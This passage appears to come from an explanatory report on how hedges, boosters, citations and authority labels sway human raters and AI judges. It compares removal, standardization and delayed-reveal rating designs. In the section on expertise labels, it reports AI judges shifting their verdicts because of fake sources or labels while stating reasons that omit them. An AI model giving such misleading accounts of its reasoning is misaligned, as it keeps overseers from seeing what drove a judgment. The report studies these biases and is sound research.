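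Feedback can change this, as Zhou and colleagues found when they extended their experiment on capital cities. New groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds against an imaginary AI assistant named Marvin. In each round, they saw Marvin's full answer, decided whether to rely on it, and then learned whether they had decided well. Relying on Marvin earned a point if the decision was correct and lost a point if it was wrong, while looking up the answer scored nothing. The researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to guard against people who weren't trying, which probably makes the scores higher than a typical group's.

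In one group, Marvin always used boosters with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones. People learned the pattern in about 20 rounds and made the right decision 97% of the time overall. In another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People relied on those answers 73% of the time, even with feedback after every round. Marvin's markers were reliable again for the last 30 rounds, but this group made the right decision in only 86% of them. A third group, which had seen five correct answers with hedges, recovered to 98%.

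Feedback therefore taught people how far to trust Marvin's confidence, but a few confident errors were enough to disrupt that learning. Raters who get no feedback can catch a confident error only by noticing it as they read. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked about 2% of the assertive answers as factually wrong, while the researchers put the true figure near 25%. When raters catch so few errors, a model that sounds sure and is wrong will seldom incur the extra loss of credibility that Tenney and colleagues observed.

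## How citations and authority cues change what raters accept

Answer A in the transplant pair has three references and the word "definitely". Hiding the references is worth the trouble only if raters often give an answer credit for references they haven't opened.

### More references, more votes

The largest body of direct evidence comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on a public website over seven weeks in spring 2025. Users asked a question and read answers from two anonymous AI models that could search the web. The answers had clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. Users could vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both at any time, without opening a source.

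The researchers then looked for features that winning answers had in common. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the reward-model formula given earlier with a different *d*:

*d* = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + coefficient × (A's lead in some feature).

If the feature is, for example, the number of citations, a positive coefficient means that answers with more citations than their rivals tended to win more often than the strength of their models would predict. The last column of the table gives the expected wins for an answer that leads its rival by one unit on a feature and is otherwise equal.

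| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Expected wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55 |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57 |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57 |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | – |

The researchers normalized the differences between answers before fitting the model, so one unit in the model does not equal one citation. We therefore can't use the coefficients to calculate how many votes Answer A's three references would add.

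Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as purely correlational. Answers with many citations may win for other reasons, such as better research. One model from the search company Perplexity won 63.9% of the time when set to use a large amount of web text, and 57.6% with a medium amount. The larger setting also led to more citations, but voters may have liked the extra information instead. Longer answers have room for more references, so some of the citation coefficient may reflect length. But models that reason before answering generally did better in the votes than similar models that don't, while citing fewer sources, so a high citation count isn't just a sign of a stronger model.

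The link was strongest for requests for analysis and was not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a much smaller sample of about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a Gemini model split each answer into claims, match each claim to its citation, and label the cited page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels.

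The coefficients for irrelevant and supporting citations are almost the same, although irrelevant ones should have helped much less if voters had followed the citations and cared about what they found. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. But some citations labeled irrelevant pointed to pages on a related topic, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter might have found such a page useful even though it didn't support the sentence. Similar coefficients also don't prove that each irrelevant citation was worth as much as each supporting one, since that depends on how the counts were normalized. The result for contradicting citations may only mean that the sample had too few of them.

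The kind of source also mattered. After allowing for the number of citations, answers did slightly better if they cited technical sites (0.073), community platforms and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). This doesn't fit the idea that voters simply defer to the most established reference work. The researchers read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events.

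The votes record which answer a person preferred, and the researchers did not treat the preferred answer as the correct one, so the votes don't show that references made people accept false claims. In a check on 100 votes, expert annotators agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random choices. A developer who trains on such votes would still reward citations that don't support anything, whatever the voters believed about the facts.

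### Restyled and missing citations in the arena

Each AI company formats its citations differently, so regular visitors to the website might recognize a company's model by its citations. To make this harder, Miroyan and colleagues showed each model's answers at random in either a standard citation format or the company's own. The format made no significant difference to votes or to the ranking of the models.

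This is direct evidence only about standardizing how citations look. Readers could see how many citations an answer had in either format, and could follow them. The result suggests that a developer can make references look alike without changing the votes much. It gives no reason to think that doing so would stop people from rewarding an answer for having references.

The other change removed citations altogether. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental with and without web search in the general arena, where users don't expect models to search. They switched off inline citations for the search version to avoid biasing the votes. In 544 comparisons, the search version won 143, the version without search won 156, and 245 were ties. The difference is not statistically significant.

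It is tempting to read this as proof that search answers lose their advantage once their citations are gone. In the search arena, where citations were visible, search models beat the model without search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. But the two contests differed in more than the citations:

- Users in the search arena expected up-to-date information and asked for it more often.
- The model without search faced many different opponents there, and only its own search version in the general arena.
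- Web search changes what an answer says, so the rival answers differed in content in both places.

A clean test of masking would show similar users the same search answers, with citations for a random half of the users and without them for the rest. The general arena had no group that saw the citations, so we can't tell from its 143 votes to 156 how many votes they would have added. The search version did win significantly more often on factual questions there, which suggests that voters could recognize some benefits of search without citations.

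### The same kind of answer with and without references

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), a randomized experiment, comes closer to such a test. The 303 participants, recruited online, each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. About a third saw no citations, a third saw one and a third saw five. Some of those shown citations saw links to websites relevant to the answer, and the others saw citations chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

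The researchers cut each ChatGPT answer to three sentences at most, searched Google for related websites, and added the results as numbers in brackets. Because ChatGPT did not choose the citations, the answers were produced in the same way for everybody. This removes the main doubt about Search Arena, where an answer with more citations might also have been better researched.

| Citations shown | Average trust | Number of ratings |
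|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust significantly, but five raised it no more than one did. If raters respond the same way, Answer A would get most of its advantage from the first of its three references, so an interface that limited every answer to one citation would remove little of that advantage.

The averages in the table combine relevant and random citations. Ding and colleagues separated them in a regression that adjusted for participants' age, education and other characteristics, and found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which is only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

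The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, but the two estimates behind that 0.13 gain each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could easily be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all of its results look more precise than they are. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that relevant citations increase trust and weak evidence that random ones do.

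Even the effect of relevant citations is modest. Individual ratings typically differed from the average by more than two points, about six times the size of the effect. But trust was already high without citations, so it had little room to rise.

The participants weren't raters in the sense used here, because nobody used their scores to train or evaluate a model. They also asked their own questions, and the researchers did not record which answers were correct. A citation that increases trust in a correct answer does no harm. To find out whether citations help errors like "1968" get past raters, an experimenter would have to add citations to answers known to be wrong and count how many raters noticed the errors.

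### Few people check

A citation's evidence can't inform a person who never looks at the source, and participants in this experiment usually didn't look. Ding and colleagues counted a check when a participant moved the mouse over a citation's number, which showed the website's address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about one in ten. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. Checking was more common among people shown five citations (59 of 101) than among those shown one (24 of 96).

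Even these figures overstate how much verification took place. A web address can show that a source is about the wrong subject, but not whether the page supports the answer. Someone who hovered over Answer A's reference to a history website would still not know that the year was wrong.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. When they checked answers with random citations, their ratings averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have removed the trust that random citations added, but the researchers did not assign anyone to check, so there are at least two other explanations. People may have checked answers they already doubted, as the researchers' theory predicts, since it treats trust as a willingness not to monitor. Or difficult questions may have both lowered trust and led to more checking.

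An experimenter could separate these explanations by choosing answers at random and requiring people to open the sources for only those answers. Any difference in trust would then come from the checking, not from doubts that led people to check.

The researchers expected participants who had checked a random citation to trust the next few answers less, but found no significant change. The sample was small, and some people may not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that raters who catch one poor reference will become more careful about the rest.

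### Fake references in front of AI judges

AI judges now do much of the raters' work, and they are easier to test than people because researchers can give them the same pair of answers twice and change only the references. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, was an early study of this kind. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues credit it with showing that fabricated citations could disrupt AI judges' accuracy.

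Ye and colleagues tested six models as judges for *authority bias*, their term for the tendency to believe statements from authority figures regardless of the evidence. They took 150 pairs of answers and had a language model invent a source for one answer in each pair, such as a book with an author, a year and a page number. They then counted how often each judge gave the same verdict as before. Because AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair, the researchers also measured how often verdicts stayed the same when the answers were unchanged.

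| AI judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake source added | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

ChatGPT changed its verdict far more often when a fake source appeared. GPT-4-Turbo hardly reacted, which suggests that added references don't fool every AI judge. With only 150 pairs, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The figures also count every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the fake source, so they don't measure only favoritism toward that answer. Invented web addresses changed verdicts less often than invented books and quotations did.

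A judge that ignores fake references may still pay too little attention to facts. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with answers from an older GPT-4 model. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone without changing the facts lowered it by 96%. The experiment did not involve citations, but it suggests that removing them would leave an AI judge with many other stylistic cues to follow.

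### Labels that claim expertise

The citation studies provide little evidence about authority cues that offer no source, such as a claim that an expert wrote the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested such labels on two AI judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence about where each text came from, such as "a human expert in the field" or an unknown source. Then they swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

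GPT-4o chose the first Reddit answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second answer to an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. The texts were identical, so the labels account for the 18-point difference. When the label said "human" instead of "expert", the difference was 7 points. Gemini's choices between stories shifted by 22 points depending on which story was labeled as human-written and which as AI-written.

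Date labels also affected the judges' choices, as authorship labels had. When one Reddit answer supposedly dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points and Gemini's by 16. Such labels can be useful when they are true, because an explanation from 1950 may be obsolete and an expert's answer is more likely to be right. But these labels had no connection to the texts, so following them did not improve a judge's choices.

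The researchers report no significance tests, and with 100 pairs a 7-point difference is seven choices. The 18-point result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one model on one set of answers. Both answers always had a label, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o favored experts or marked down unknown sources. Human raters may respond differently from either model.

Both judges had to give a short reason for each choice. They wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels. In the case studies by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, AI judges said they preferred answers because of their citations. This may be because a citation is part of the answer and seems a respectable reason to prefer it, while a label added from outside does not. A developer who relied on the judges' stated reasons could therefore miss the influence of such labels, and would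 have to swap or remove the labels to see whether the verdicts changed.

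## Three ways to hide the cues: removal, standardization and delayed reveal

A developer who wants raters to judge the transplant pair on the year alone has to hide "definitely", "I think", "I'm not certain" and the three references. Removal deletes them, standardization converts them to a uniform form such as a score out of 100, and delayed reveal withholds them until the rater has judged the year. The table shows what a rater would see in each case, using invented scores of 95 and 40.

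| Design | Answer A on the screen | Answer B on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | "It was 1968" | "It was 1967" |
| Standardization | "It was 1968", confidence 95/100, three identical source tags | "It was 1967", confidence 40/100, no source tag |
| Delayed reveal, before the verdict | "It was 1968" | "It was 1967" |
| Delayed reveal, after the verdict | "It was definitely 1968", three references | "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain" |

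In all three designs, software first has to find the cues and produce a version of each answer without them. The developer should also keep the original, because a rater who approves an edited sentence such as "It was 1967" has approved something the model did not write.

### Removal

With removal, an answer goes through these steps on its way to becoming a rating:

1. Software marks the hedges, boosters, authority cues and citations in both answers.
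2. A program deletes them and repairs the grammar.
3. An editor compares a sample of the results with the originals, to catch deletions that changed a claim.
4. The rater sees only the edited pair, looks up the year if necessary, and picks an answer or calls a tie.
5. The database stores the choice with the original and edited text of each answer.

Citations are easier to delete than hedges if the model writes them in a fixed format. To build *HAGRID*, a dataset of AI answers with citations, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to put its citations in square brackets and used a pattern-matching program to discard answers that broke the format. A program can delete a bracketed citation from the end of a sentence without changing the claim, but a sentence with the citation built into its wording, as in "according to [1]", has to be rewritten.

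The WebGPT evaluation against Reddit answers stripped the references from the model's answers before contractors compared them. Contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, though that figure doesn't show how much removal affected their choices. Nakano and colleagues give reasons to doubt that removal fully worked. The model still wrote in a different style from Reddit users, which could reveal which answer was which. Some Reddit answers also kept their links, and because the contractors were told not to follow them, the links may have counted against those answers. Removal should therefore cover both answers in a pair.

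They also found accuracy hard to judge without references, because raters often need expertise even when they have a search engine. A rater can look up the year of a famous operation in a minute. But deleting the references for a claim about drug interactions may leave the rater with little to judge by except how plausible the answer sounds.

### A plain sentence still sounds confident

A sentence still conveys a level of confidence after its hedge is deleted. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on capital cities, people relied on plain openings about as often as on openings with boosters. Other research suggests that people estimate a speaker's confidence even when the speaker gives no verbal sign of it.

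Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch a person or a machine make a series of choices. In most experiments, the choice was which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how confident the person or machine had seemed. Neither stated any confidence, and the researchers matched their accuracy and response times.

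| Task and description of the machine | Participants | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern; a robot with human timing | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern; a robot with fast, regular timing | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern; a computer algorithm | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the larger or smaller of two countries by population; a computer algorithm | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
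| Naming the emotion on a face; a computer algorithm | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Participants credited the machine with more confidence in every task that had an objectively correct answer. For emotions, there was no significant difference overall.

The researchers suspected that the gap came from beliefs about what machines are good at, and tested this in another experiment. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). A rater who has come to think highly of a model may likewise read more certainty into its plain answers.

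This evidence is indirect because participants watched choices rather than reading answers, and the researchers did not delete any hedges. The task about countries is the most similar to the transplant question, and its gap was only four points. Still, the results make it doubtful that raters would treat "It was 1967" as conveying no particular level of confidence.

When raters compare two answers from AI models, any extra confidence they attribute to machines should apply to both, so it gives them no reason to choose 1968 over 1967. This confidence matters more when they mark a single answer as right or wrong. Once a hedge is removed, they may accept an error that the hedge would have prompted them to look up.

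Speed can also be a cue. Participants attributed more confidence to faster choices, whether a person or a robot made them. Many chat interfaces display an answer word by word as the model produces it, so a rating interface that did the same might make the slower answer seem less sure. Showing both complete answers at the same time avoids this.

Developers could also tell raters that the interface deletes expressions of certainty. The notice would correct the false impression that the model had asserted everything outright, but raters might forget it by their hundredth pair.

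### Standardization

Standardization keeps information about confidence but hides how each answer worded it. Software converts the phrase that expresses confidence to a number and prints it in the same place beside every answer. It also replaces each citation with an identical tag. The rater judges these versions of the answers, and the database stores the verdict, the numbers and the original wording.

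The conversion requires knowing how sure each phrase sounds to people. Earlier work relied on a list of 18 phrases, such as "highly likely" and "about even". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, wanted to cover the much greater variety of phrases that models use. They had four models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, then recruited online workers to score how sure the answers sounded, from 0 to 100, in a random sample of 10,000. Five people scored each answer.

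Only 12,762 of those scores, about 26%, passed the screening. The researchers first identified workers who had followed an instruction to give 0 to outright refusals such as "I can't definitively answer that". At each confidence level, they calculated the average and standard deviation of these workers' scores, then discarded any worker's score that was more than one standard deviation from that average. If all the workers had scored like this first group, and the scores had followed a bell curve, about 68% would have passed.

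Tao and colleagues attribute the bad scores to carelessness and fatigue, and some workers had plainly ignored the instructions by giving refusals a score of 100. But the rule also discards scores from an honest reader who takes "I think" to mean 85 when most people take it to mean 60. It could also discard accurate scores, because the limits depended on how much confidence the model had been told to express. If a model told to express low confidence wrote something that sounded fairly sure, readers who noticed would fall outside the limits. We therefore can't tell how much of the 26% is carelessness and how much is real disagreement.

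The final test set has 1,622 expressions, each with at least three remaining scores. The moderate level accounts for 988 of them and the high level for only 64, although each level made up about a fifth of the original sample. The set therefore has few examples of boosters like "definitely", which a masking interface most needs to score accurately.

Tao and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict a sentence's score. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they just asked it for a score. The small model took just over a second on a workload that took GPT-5 about eleven minutes, so it is fast enough to score every answer that raters see. However, its error was measured against an average of the scores that passed screening, and an individual reader's score may be much further from the model's prediction.

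Suppose five raters would read Answer B's "I think it was 1967, though I'm not certain" as confidence levels of 25, 35, 40, 45 and 55. The interface shows all of them the average, 40, which removes one source of noise because they no longer disagree about what the phrase means. A program that scores whole sentences can also give a number to a plain one like "It was 1968", so raters don't have to supply their own.

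The number measures how sure an answer sounds, which can be far from its chance of being right. Tao and colleagues used their program to score answers to difficult factual questions from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Excluding refusals, the average gap between the confidence in the wording and the share of correct answers was 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34 points. A rater who read "95/100" as a 95% chance of being correct could be badly misled, so the label should make clear that the score measures how confident the wording sounds.

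Even with a clear label, raters can still see how confident each answer is. A rater who would have taken "definitely" as a sign of knowledge can take 95 the same way, and two numbers on one scale may be easier to compare than two phrases. Giving both answers the same number would hide the difference but would misstate the confidence of at least one.

Identical source tags have a similar limit. They hide the names of famous publishers, but raters can still see that Answer A has three sources and Answer B has none. In Search Arena, a shared citation format made no significant difference to votes. Standardization can stop a model from gaining an advantage through its phrasing or formatting, but the model can still gain by expressing more confidence or citing more sources.

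### Delayed reveal

The clearest published model for delayed reveal comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They wanted to know whether a model's statements were supported by the document it had drawn on, and split each rating into two questions:

1. The annotator sees the model's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source document, and answers yes or no to whether all of the information is understandable.
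2. If the answer is yes, the document appears, and the annotator decides whether it supports everything in the output. The test is whether one could truthfully put "according to the document" in front of the statement.

If the annotator answers no to the question about understanding, the task ends there. Five people rated each output, and the majority decided.

Rashkin and colleagues hid the source document so that annotators would not use it to fill gaps in the output. One practice summary reported that seismologists put "the magnitude" at 7.9, without saying which earthquake it meant. An annotator with the news article open would know, and might not notice that the summary left it out. Rashkin and colleagues describe hiding the source as crucial for keeping annotators strict, but they base this on their experience with the task and give no figures from a version with the source visible.

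The annotators were still more lenient than experts. Two of the researchers rated 50 summaries, and individual annotators agreed with them 60% of the time on whether a summary was understandable, which is no better than chance. They agreed 86% of the time on whether the article supported the summary.

Annotators judged whether replies were understandable and whether the source fully supported them, not whether they were true. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, they found 98% of one model's replies understandable, but only 40% of those fully supported by the source. The instructions for the support question told annotators to ignore whether the source itself was correct, which the researchers left to a separate task.

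If one of Answer A's references wrongly gave 1968, A would pass both tests, because its claim is clear and that source supports it. Answer B gives the right year but no source, so it could not count as supported. The study is direct evidence that raters of model outputs can work in two stages, but the protocol would not catch the error in the transplant pair.

To catch it, a developer would have to replace the question about understanding with a content judgment. The rater would see "It was 1968" and "It was 1967", look up the date if necessary, and mark each answer correct, incorrect or impossible to tell. The interface would save those verdicts, then show the original wording and references. The rater would next judge whether the sources support the claims and whether each answer expressed suitable confidence. The database would store the two sets of judgments separately.

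A verdict of "not understandable" ended the task, but in this version raters should still check the references after a verdict of "incorrect". Otherwise the developer would not learn whether Answer A had invented its sources or misread real ones.

Delayed reveal has the same weakness as removal while the rater is judging content, because a sentence without its hedge may sound too sure. But raters can report a faulty edit once they see the original. For example, a rater might mark "Ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding" as exaggerated, then see that the original was "Ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding" and report that the edit caused the exaggeration.

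The design can also fail after the rating if the developer trains the reward model only on an overall preference that raters give once they have seen everything, as in WebGPT. The cues could then influence the only judgment used in training, even if the raters had judged the year carefully beforehand.

### Whether the rater can change the verdict

Asking for the content judgment before the reveal protects it only if the rater can't revise it afterward. A rater might mark 1967 as correct, see Answer A's three references, and then change the verdict without opening any of them. A database that keeps only the latest verdict would record the influence of the references as a judgment of content.

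A lock prevents this, but it also preserves honest mistakes. The same rater might have marked 1968 as correct, then found 1967 in a reference. To capture such corrections, the interface can lock the original verdict and let the rater add a revised one, with a reason and a link to the passage that changed their mind. The developer could then compare revisions by raters who opened a source with revisions by raters who only saw that sources existed.

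The developer should decide before collecting any ratings which verdict to use for training. Using the locked verdict keeps out the cues' influence but loses the rater's corrections. A reasonable compromise is to accept a revision only when the rater points to a passage in the source, though this takes more of the rater's time.

A lock does not affect how hard raters try before the reveal. Raters who know that references are coming may guess the year and wait for them. Showing references after only some pairs, chosen unpredictably, would give raters less reason to wait.

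### Pairs of answers

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge one output at a time, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. When raters compare two answers, the interface has to collect both content judgments before it reveals any hidden cues from either answer. If it revealed Answer A's references first, and one of them gave the year as 1967, the rater would learn that Answer B was right before judging it. The same applies to InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers, where one early reveal could affect every later judgment.

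Masking can also make two answers identical. "It was definitely 1967" and "I think it was 1967" both become "It was 1967", so raters should call their content a tie. When WebGPT's raters called a tie, Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model to predict a 50% chance for each answer, which pushes the two scores together. That is right for content, but it doesn't show which level of confidence was better. Raters can judge that separately under delayed reveal, once they have seen the original wording, but they can't under removal, so a developer using removal might as well skip such pairs and save the money.

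A comparison alone can also hide that both answers are wrong. If the pair had been 1968 and 1969, a rater might prefer 1968 because it is closer to the correct year, and the reward model would learn only that 1968 was the better answer. Raters can avoid this by marking each answer correct or incorrect before choosing between them, but this adds two judgments per pair.

### What the extra judgments cost

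Rashkin and colleagues recorded how long their annotators took per rating. This time covered both questions when both applied. During the trial run, annotators also had to write down their reasons.

| Type of output | Trial run, with written reasons | Start of regular work | End of regular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 375 seconds | 137 seconds | 73 seconds |
| News summaries | 687 seconds | 308 seconds | 264 seconds |
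| Descriptions of tables | 325 seconds | 238 seconds | 194 seconds |

The raters worked much faster once they had practiced and stopped writing reasons for their ratings. But five people rated each output, so even at the final speed a conversational answer took about six minutes of paid time in total and a summary about 22. The raters were full-time annotators with training and a supervisor, and casual crowdworkers might not become as fast.

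Kamalloo and colleagues had four specialist annotators judge whether answers were informative, meaning that they gave a useful response to the question, and whether the quoted passages supported them. Judging support took three to five times as long as judging informativeness, because annotators had to read every passage that the answer cited. The whole project took about 1,400 hours at $15.20 an hour, or roughly $21,000 in wages. The annotators judged informativeness for all 3,214 answers in the training set, but the budget allowed them to judge support for only 754.

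Those annotators had short passages in front of them. A rater who has to open three web pages and search for the relevant sentence would probably take longer. Judging whether an answer is useful may take less time than checking whether it is true, so the ratio of three to five may not hold between a support check and a content judgment.

Most of this time goes to reading sources, which raters must do whenever a developer asks them to check support, whether or not the interface hides anything first. The delay itself only requires raters to save a verdict and look at the answers again. Neither study timed the same task with and without the delay, so the exact time it adds is unknown.

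A developer can save time by having raters check sources for only some pairs. Suppose a content judgment takes one minute per answer and a support check takes three to five. For 1,000 pairs with one rater each, the content judgments take about 33 hours, and checking support for every answer adds 100 to 167 hours. Checking a quarter of the pairs adds 25 to 42 hours. The developer should choose that quarter at random, because raters left to choose may check mainly the answers they doubt and skip the references under a convincing answer like A.

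## What experiments on blinding and on judging first have found

No published experiment appears to have shown raters the same model answers with and without their hedges, boosters or citations and compared how often they judged the content correctly. Such an experiment would mask the answers for a random half of the raters, then count the wrong answers each group accepted and the right ones it rejected. The evidence on whether masking improves judgments is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of people judging research papers, news stories, patients, job applicants and X-rays.

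Two studies of AI answers come close to testing whether readers judge answers better when confidence wording is hidden. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers rewrote a model's explanations to sound more or less certain, and readers' confidence in the answers changed with the wording. They compared different wordings but did not test the effect of hiding them.

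Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between AI answers to scientific questions. These raters could open the cited sources. Answers were 1.8 points more likely to win with a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of their sources, and 3.5 points less likely to win with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations. In Search Arena, by contrast, answers with more citations won more often. Specialists may therefore treat citations differently than the general public does, and hiding citations from specialists could raise the ratings of answers that cite the same few papers repeatedly. This evidence is direct but correlational, because nobody hid the citations.

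### A famous name, an unknown name and no name

Hiding an author's name can affect peer review, in which scientists judge a paper before a journal publishes it. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had a finance journal send out a paper that two of them had written together. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. Reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on an otherwise identical manuscript, and could not find the paper online.

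| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

All of these reviewers had accepted an invitation that named no author, so the differences don't come from Smith's name attracting more sympathetic reviewers.

The name also changed answers to narrower questions. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were more likely than those who saw Inoua's to agree that the same data supported the conclusions. This fits Hosking and colleagues' suspicion that first impressions affect how raters of AI answers judge individual facts.

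Huber and colleagues had no independent measure of the paper's quality, so we can't tell which group judged it most accurately. If the paper deserved publication, the reviewers who saw Smith's name were the most accurate. The experiment also used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors.

Weaker cues can have much smaller effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that carried the names of more or less prestigious countries and universities, and found only weak evidence that the country or university affected the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities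 and top companies.

The results for Smith and Inoua are good evidence that a cue can change expert judgments, but they don't measure how much a booster such as "definitely" changes a rater's judgment of whether a date is correct. Reviewers may know about the career behind a scientist's name, whereas a model can write "definitely" in any sentence. Reviewers are also specialists with a whole paper to examine.

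### News stories with the publisher hidden

News stories make a better test because researchers can check whether they are true. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 24 headlines, half true and half false. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and the third saw both the address and a large banner with the publisher's logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. A second experiment with 1,845 people also found that the banner made no difference, but it had no group with the publisher hidden.

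The publisher's name probably added little because headlines from trusted publishers usually looked plausible on their own, and many from distrusted publishers did not. In a further experiment with 2,007 people, the name mattered when the publisher's reputation didn't match how plausible the headline looked. People believed a plausible headline less when they learned it came from a distrusted site, and an implausible one more when they learned it came from a mainstream publisher.

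That reaction to distrusted sites could mislead people. The researchers checked 120 plausible headlines from such sites and found that 65 were entirely true, 34 were at least partly false and 21 could not be settled either way. Showing the publisher would therefore have reduced belief in more true headlines than false ones.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, found that raters did slightly worse when the publisher was hidden. They recruited 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each person read the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, and half of them also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

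When raters could see the publisher, the correlation between their average ratings and the fact-checkers' ratings was 0.03 to 0.06 higher. The difference was statistically significant only with 24 or more ratings per article. Twelve raters per article who didn't know the publisher agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as eight who did, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.58. A developer who hides a useful cue may therefore be able to make up for it by paying for more raters.

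The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.62 on average, so the masked crowd did reasonably well. But combining the crowd's ratings averaged out individual errors, which wasn't possible for most InstructGPT comparisons because they had only one label.

Of the studies on hiding, these two are the most similar to rating AI answers, because ordinary people judged factual claims and the researchers knew or investigated the truth. Neither supports the idea that hiding a source will by itself make people much better at spotting falsehoods. But a publisher's name reflects the track record of everything it publishes, while a citation in an AI answer may be irrelevant or invented. Participants in Allen and colleagues' study also judged from the headline and opening lines alone, and a rater who looks up each claim would have less need of the publisher's name.

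### Assessors who don't know who got the treatment

In many clinical trials, an assessor judges whether each patient has improved. A blinded assessor does this without knowing which patients had the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient could function.

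The researchers divided the non-blinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. The average result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors put a treatment's odds ratio at 0.80, non-blinded assessors would typically put it at about 0.51. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later made the same comparison in 66 trials with 9,451 patients and got 0.71, a somewhat smaller exaggeration.

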